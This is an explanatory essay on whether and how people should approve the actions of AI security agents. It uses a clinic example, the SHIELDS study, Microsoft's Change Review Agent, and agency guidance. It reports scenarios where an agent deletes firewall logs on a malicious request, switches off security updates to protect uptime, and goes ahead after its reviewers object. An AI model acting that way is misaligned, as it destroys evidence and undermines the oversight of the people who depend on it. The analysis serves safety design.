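### What rollback cannot restore

A rollback can't undo a data leak. If an agent opens the clinic's database to the internet for an hour and somebody copies the patient records, closing it again blocks later access but doesn't remove the copy.

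Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work done since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. In all eight such cases, restoring the saved file removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A method that compared the versions kept the later work in all eight, but it removed the agent's edit only in the four cases where the two changes were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

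Suppose the clinic's agent takes a snapshot on Sunday night, updates the server and discovers a fault at noon on the Monday of vaccination week. Restoring the snapshot would erase the 300 bookings made that morning, and patients would arrive for appointments that no longer existed. The server would still pass a check that it was back to its earlier state. The clinic needs to save the new bookings separately before restoring the snapshot.

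Rollback can't undo a missed attack either. If a faulty update stops the security software from recording activity over a weekend, rolling it back on Monday restarts the recording but can't show who got in on Saturday. Restoring a whole machine may also erase traces an intruder left. The joint guidance from May 2026 recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, according to TechInformed.

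Many agents lack a basic way to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that the ability to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still. An agent has to record each change, and the information that led to it, when it acts. Otherwise, if it later learns that the information was false, it has no list of changes to repair.

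### SHIELDS, an agent that checks its own repairs

An agent can also check a change before making it, as in Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*. SHIELDS changes the settings of Linux computers to meet security standards that the US Defense Department publishes. A scanner called OpenSCAP compares a machine with the standard and lists every setting that falls short. SHIELDS then passes each finding through four AI agents:

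- The triage agent decides whether the finding is safe to fix automatically.
- The remedy agent proposes a fix and, after review, carries it out.
- The review agent judges whether the fix would work.
- The quality assurance agent looks for harm to the rest of the system.

Both reviewers are supposed to approve a fix before the remedy agent applies it. The scanner then rechecks the setting. If a reviewer objects or the scan fails, the remedy agent tries again with the new information, up to three times. A fixed filter excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting.

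Hamara and colleagues tested six AI models on three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best result, fixing 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the machine with the most problems. It fixed 32 of 60 on the medium machine and 4 of 13 on the smallest. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the larger workload included more easy, mechanical repairs. They also say the largest machine started with about 250 findings, but don't explain why the results count only 150. Measured against 250, the 110 fixes would be 44%.

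The repeat scan is the strongest part of the design, because the scanner doesn't share the AI model's errors. The reviewers are less independent, since the same model plays all four roles in each test. They also can't always stop a change, because the remedy agent is instructed to go ahead with its best plan if they reject three plans in a row.

The scanner checks whether a setting meets the standard, not whether the machine can still do its job. Each test began with a clean copy of a virtual machine that no business depended on. If a repair had stopped invoices from printing, nobody would have complained, and the finding would still have counted as fixed. The 73% therefore doesn't show how many repairs would be safe on a firm's own computers. Hamara and colleagues leave to future work a formal rollback system and reviewers that consider the software each machine is meant to run.

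## When someone else should make the decision

Limits and rollback reduce the harm from a bad approval, but sometimes the agent shouldn't ask the clinic's manager at all. Asking her is worthwhile if she knows something that could change the decision and can answer before the delay does more harm than her answer prevents. For example, she can say whether the agent can restart the server this morning, but she could only guess whether a patch is sound.

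Someone or something else could decide instead:

| Who decides | What they know best | What they may not know | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | The flaw and the state of the machine | Why a service matters this week | Seconds |
| The software's maker | How the patch behaves on other machines | Local programs and schedules | None, since the maker decides before release |
| A human expert or managed service | Whether a fix is sound | Local needs, unless somebody explains them | Minutes to days |
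| A second AI | Whatever separate evidence it has | The same things as the first, if both use the same evidence | Seconds |

### The dispute over removing approval

In AFCEA's *The Intent Architect*, a prize-winning essay from 2026, the technology journalist David Geer calls human approval a "catastrophic bottleneck". He imagines an attacker who enters a company's network through a supplier. The company's security software detects the intrusion, but an overworked analyst takes 20 minutes to respond, and by then the data is gone. Geer would have a person set the aims beforehand and review the agent's actions afterwards, so that the agent can act at once. He expects AI to deal with the 90% of attacks that follow known patterns, which would leave people free to study the rest.

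Anthropic argues for automatic screening because human approvals catch little. Its paid testers let most dangerous commands through, while its screening model blocked most of them. Scale may add to the problem, since companies will soon run thousands of agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by contrast, six national cyber security agencies call for human approval of high-impact actions because one wrong decision could delete important data. Simon argued for keeping a person involved because of local knowledge, which security software often lacks. Consent is another reason to involve people. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of home computer users, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) argue that people still need a say in updates because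 they don't want all of them and restarts interrupt what they are doing.

Geer's 20 minutes and 90% are illustrations, not measurements. His example of a good instruction shows how much his plan relies on local knowledge. In it, the agent must keep core services running 99.9% of the time and instantly isolate any machine that an intruder seems to be using to move through the network. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the intruder is on the clinic's booking server, the agent can't isolate that server for a morning and still meet the target. Someone who knows the clinic has to decide in advance which aim comes first.

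Geer also wants agents to install their own patches instantly, and cites research systems that prove mathematically that a patch works. Such a proof, like a test, covers only what someone thought to specify. His argument is much stronger for isolating a machine than for patching one.

The two sides disagree partly about facts: how quickly harm follows if nobody acts, how well the reviewer can tell good actions from bad, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether the reviewer could have written down in advance what they know. These facts differ between actions, so the same clinic may need approval for one action but not another.

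Suppose the agent detects an intruder on the booking server and wants to disconnect it. One alarm in ten is false, and disconnecting the server for a false alarm costs the clinic $3,000 in lost bookings. A reviewer who recognised every false alarm would therefore save $300 per alarm on average. But suppose the review takes 20 minutes, which gives a real intruder a 10% chance of copying the records, and the theft would cost $200,000. Because nine alarms in ten are real, the delay costs an average of $18,000 per alarm, so the agent should act without waiting for a review.

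Now suppose there is no intruder and the agent wants to patch the server during vaccination week. If the chance of an attack within 14 days is 10%, asking the manager saves $1,900 before counting the cost of delay, because she knows about the campaign and will choose to block uploads instead. Each hour of delay costs about $60 in added risk of attack. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if she answers in 20 minutes, which costs $20, but not if she takes more than about 32 hours. A request sent on Friday evening may wait twice that long. The agent could avoid most of the cost of waiting by blocking uploads until she replies.

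### What security professionals would hand over

*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 security professionals from 23 organisations, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. Most were heads of information security, with an average of 15 years' experience. The researchers described five levels of autonomy and asked the interviewees which would suit each of their own tasks.

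- **Support a decision:** summarise information for a risk assessment, or draft a policy.
- **Act after approval:** respond to a major incident, including by patching or isolating machines.
- **Act unless a person objects:** take steps with far-reaching effects or effects that are hard to reverse. The interviewees had trouble applying this level to actual tasks.
- **Act and inform a person:** run automated penetration tests, or configure firewalls.
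- **Act without reporting each step:** monitor systems continuously, or assign and check users' access rights.

So even experts, who can judge a patch far better than the clinic's manager, wanted to approve patches after a serious incident. They would give AI more freedom when a task was urgent or its result was reversible. If an attack would be expensive and the response could be undone, they preferred an AI that reacted too quickly to one that hesitated.

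Some people held both views in the dispute. One manager pointed out that ransomware, which locks files until the organisation pays, sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection, so people have to respond quickly. But the same manager lacked "the basic trust that no unnecessary damage will be done" by autonomous systems.

The interviewees often gave context and responsibility as reasons to keep people involved. One said that AI isn't very good at applying general knowledge to a particular company and its risks. Another wanted a human to bear the responsibility for drastic actions. But Roch and colleagues warn that if experts check everything, AI can't relieve them of repetitive work or respond in time to an attack.

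These are opinions about largely hypothetical tools from a small, mostly male group of managers. The interviews ended more than a year before Microsoft presented its remediation agent. Some of the answers also look too trusting now, because a mistake in a firewall's configuration can cut a clinic off from its payment company, and badly assigned access rights can open patient records to the wrong staff.

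Newer evidence on how people use agents comes mainly from software developers and shows a different pattern. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. They have come to rely on the right to object, the level that the security managers found hardest to apply.

### Letting the software's maker decide

Automatic updates remove the owner's decision almost entirely, which can work well for browsers. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used Google's web server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new versions of four browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome's active users had the latest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself silently, while Opera's users had to reinstall the program.

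Duebendorfer worked for Google, and people who chose Chrome in 2009 may have been unusually keen on new software. But that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 73 percentage points between Chrome and Opera. The figures measure how many people were up to date, not how many attacks the updates prevented.

Home users lost some control and understanding in return. Wash and colleagues compared what 37 Windows 7 users wanted and believed about their computers with the computers' logs. They found that 28 of the users misunderstood what their computers were doing, and over half could not get their computers to do what they intended. Someone who believes they have switched off automatic restarts can lose an evening's work when the computer restarts overnight.

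The maker is well placed to judge whether a patch is sound because it wrote the program and gets reports from millions of machines, which can reveal a fault that wouldn't show up on five laptops. It can also reverse its own mistakes quickly, as Microsoft did with a faulty Windows fix in 2020, but the CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage a faulty update can do before the maker reverses it.

For a home computer, automatic updates are usually the better choice. The owner can rarely judge a patch, a restart is only a minor interruption, and attackers may start using a flaw before the owner has even heard of it. The owner can still usefully decide when to restart, or whether to hold back an update that would stop a printer from working. Software makers could ask about those choices without asking whether to accept a security fix. They could also deliver security fixes separately from new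 features, so that owners don't have to accept a redesigned menu to get a fix.

The clinic's booking server is a harder case. Its maker may know that the new version works in 99 clinics out of 100 but not know about this clinic's label printer or vaccination campaign. Automatic installation would suit the clinic better if the maker let the clinic choose the hours for updates and postpone an update for a limited time.

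### Asking an expert

A small firm that can't employ a security specialist can pay a managed service, a company that looks after the security of many clients. But Roch and colleagues cite an estimate that the world was short of 3.4 million cyber security workers in 2022, and many of those in work report heavy stress. Sending every approval request to experts could therefore cause the same approval fatigue in people whose time is more expensive.

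An expert can answer a question once for many clinics if the answer is the same for all of them, such as whether a patch closes the flaw in the version of the booking software they run. If the expert charges $200 an hour and takes two hours to review the patch, the review costs $400, or $8 per clinic if 50 clinics share it. Each manager still has to decide whether their own clinic's server can restart at ten on Tuesday, because that answer varies, but the decision takes only a minute.

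A managed service can also learn from its other clients. If the update breaks online booking at the first three clinics, the service can warn the other 47, which no manager could do alone. But staff at the service may know little about each clinic. One of the professionals in Roch and colleagues' study complained that an AI "doesn't know my company", and an outside expert who has never spoken to the receptionists has much the same problem. The service should therefore approve the fix itself but leave the clinic to approve its timing and the interruption it causes.

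If the clinic's manager hires a security service, she still has to judge its work, and she can't easily tell a careful review from a careless one, just as she can't tell a sound patch from an unsound one. She can ask the service how quickly it answers at weekends, whether it tests patches with its own attacks, and whether it earns more when it recommends more work. Mitchell and colleagues proposed testing reviewers with planted errors, which would give her better evidence, but she would need another expert to plant them.

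### Microsoft's Change Review Agent

In Microsoft Intune, an organisation can require a second administrator to approve certain changes. Administrators cannot approve their own requests, whatever their rank. Microsoft has built an AI agent, the Change Review Agent, to advise the second administrator on requests to run PowerShell scripts, which are lists of commands that can change or delete almost anything on a Windows computer.

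An administrator starts the agent by hand. Microsoft describes three steps:

1. The agent gathers information about threats from Defender, about risky user accounts from Entra ID (Microsoft's sign-in service), and about the request and similar past requests from Intune.
2. It assesses the script using predefined logic.
3. It makes recommendations for up to ten requests per run and lists the factors behind each.

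According to Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent*, the agent recommends "Approve" for a low-risk request, "Reject" for a high-risk one, or "Needs more info" if it couldn't fully assess the risk. The administrator always makes the final decision and can add a note explaining it. The agent was in public preview when Microsoft wrote the guide.

For MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center*, Ben Whitmore gave the agent a script that tried to delete files from the folder containing Windows. The agent rated the risk as medium and recommended "Needs more info", because it lacked information such as the script's purpose. Whitmore approved the request, ran the agent again and got the same result. When he gave the script to ChatGPT, ChatGPT identified it as dangerous.

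Whitmore concluded that the agent relies mainly on who made the request and how similar requests fared, and gives little weight to what the script does. That fits Microsoft's description, but Whitmore inferred it from one script and an early version of the agent, and works for a company that sells patching software. The agent also didn't recommend approval. An administrator who followed its advice would have looked more closely and, with some knowledge of PowerShell, seen the problem.

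A more worrying case would be a dangerous script from a trusted colleague with a clean record. If the agent does rely mainly on reputation, it might recommend approval, and the administrator is least likely to read a script when the agent recommends approving it. The layout may add to the risk because the list puts the recommended action before the name of the request. The administrator therefore reads "Approve" or "Reject" before opening the script, and may anchor on that recommendation.

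### When a second AI adds evidence

Two reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each approves 20% of unsound fixes, and the clinic installs a fix only if both approve it. The chance that an unsound fix gets through is

u² + r × u(1 − u)

where u is 20% and r is the correlation between their mistakes. At r = 0 the mistakes are unrelated, and only 4% of unsound fixes get through. At r = 1 both reviewers always miss the same ones, so 20% get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Halfway between, at r = 0.5, it is 12%.

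A second AI is likely to repeat the first one's errors if it uses the same model, reads the same description of the flaw, or sees the first AI's reasoning before forming a judgement. For example, the first fix for Copy Fail contained an error, and the AI graders in the 1Password study missed most copies of that error because they treated the fix as correct.

A second system is a more reliable check when it gathers new evidence than when it only gives another opinion on the same evidence. It could attack the patched program, try to connect from outside, or scan the machine's settings again. Using a different company's model may also help, but it could still miss the same problems as the first if both learned from similar code. The organisation can check for this by giving both models a set of known bad fixes and counting how many they both miss.

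The six agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents plus a person when the stakes are high. In one failure scenario they describe, an agent produces false information under strain and later agents accept it as true. Three approvals in a row would then all rest on the first agent's mistake.

### Who answers for a bad change

Suppose the clinic's manager approves a patch that leaves one way in open to attackers, and someone copies the patient records. The approval log shows her name beside a technical judgement she couldn't make. The clinic may then blame her and leave the process unchanged, so her successor will approve bad patches too.

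Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define in their policies who is legally accountable. They warn that when several agents each handle part of a task, it can be hard to find out which one caused the harm. They don't divide the responsibility themselves. For the clinic, a fair division would follow what each party could know and control:

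- Whoever wrote the patch answers for whether it closes the flaw and leaves the software working.
- The agent's supplier answers for whether the agent stayed within its permissions and reported its work accurately.
- The managed service answers for the quality of its review.
- The manager answers for the limits she set and for what she told the agent about the clinic.

Contracts may divide liability differently, and software licences commonly limit what a maker has to pay. Patients will probably still hold the clinic responsible, no matter who chose the patch. The clinic should therefore settle these questions before it lets an agent change anything.

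Responsibility also depends on good records. Microsoft's logs for the Change Review Agent leave out the details of its recommendations, and removing the agent deletes its suggestions. After a bad script runs, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the administrator followed the agent's advice or ignored it, unless the administrator recorded this in the approval note.

The Change Review Agent also runs under the identity of the administrator who set it up. The six agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, so that anyone reading the logs can tell its actions from a person's. This matters more for an agent that installs patches than for one that only gives advice, because a shared identity could make a patching agent's mistake look like the administrator's.

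### Official guidance

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand an agent's authority gradually. Automatically patching a hospital's servers is hard to describe as low-risk, so an organisation that followed this advice strictly would not yet let an agent do it.

The agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that mistook a dangerous change for a routine one would skip the check meant to catch the mistake.

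In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs patches has broad access to a company's machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and destroys evidence. An administrator who saw only "Install security patch?" would have approved the request. In another example, an agent that has to maximise uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

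The guidance is advisory, and it covers when to involve a person in more detail than who that person should be. The agencies recommend teaching staff about AI. That should help the clinic's manager understand that agents make mistakes, but it won't teach her to recognise an unsafe patch.

### The EU AI Act

European law goes further on who should oversee AI. The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, according to Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the same article. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary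 support".

If a clinic manager had to approve patches but couldn't judge them, she would hardly meet that standard. A manager who had the knowledge but could be fired for refusing an update would lack the authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

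Most security agents probably won't count as high-risk even then. In critical infrastructure, the category covers "safety components", and a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this exclusion to an AI system that monitors an electricity network for cyber attacks. The category also applies only to operators that a government has designated as critical, so the same system may be high-risk at one company and not at another.

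The exclusion depends on the word "solely". The draft guidelines treat an AI system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies to monitor a grid's stability or shutdown procedures, so an agent that did this as well as hunting for intruders might be high-risk. An agent built into a regulated product such as a medical scanner might be too, if it served a safety function there. The July regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the guidelines were still a draft when these summaries appeared, so what counts as high-risk could change. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that human oversight alone isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, so adding an approval button won't do it.

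One of the Act's duties does apply to ordinary security agents. Organisations that supply or use AI must take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", whatever the level of risk. Until July, the duty was stricter, and they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Even where the stricter rules apply, making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider could add a warning about over-reliance to every approval screen, but a tired administrator would soon stop reading that too. A regulator would learn more by asking how many bad changes, planted as a test, the overseers had caught.
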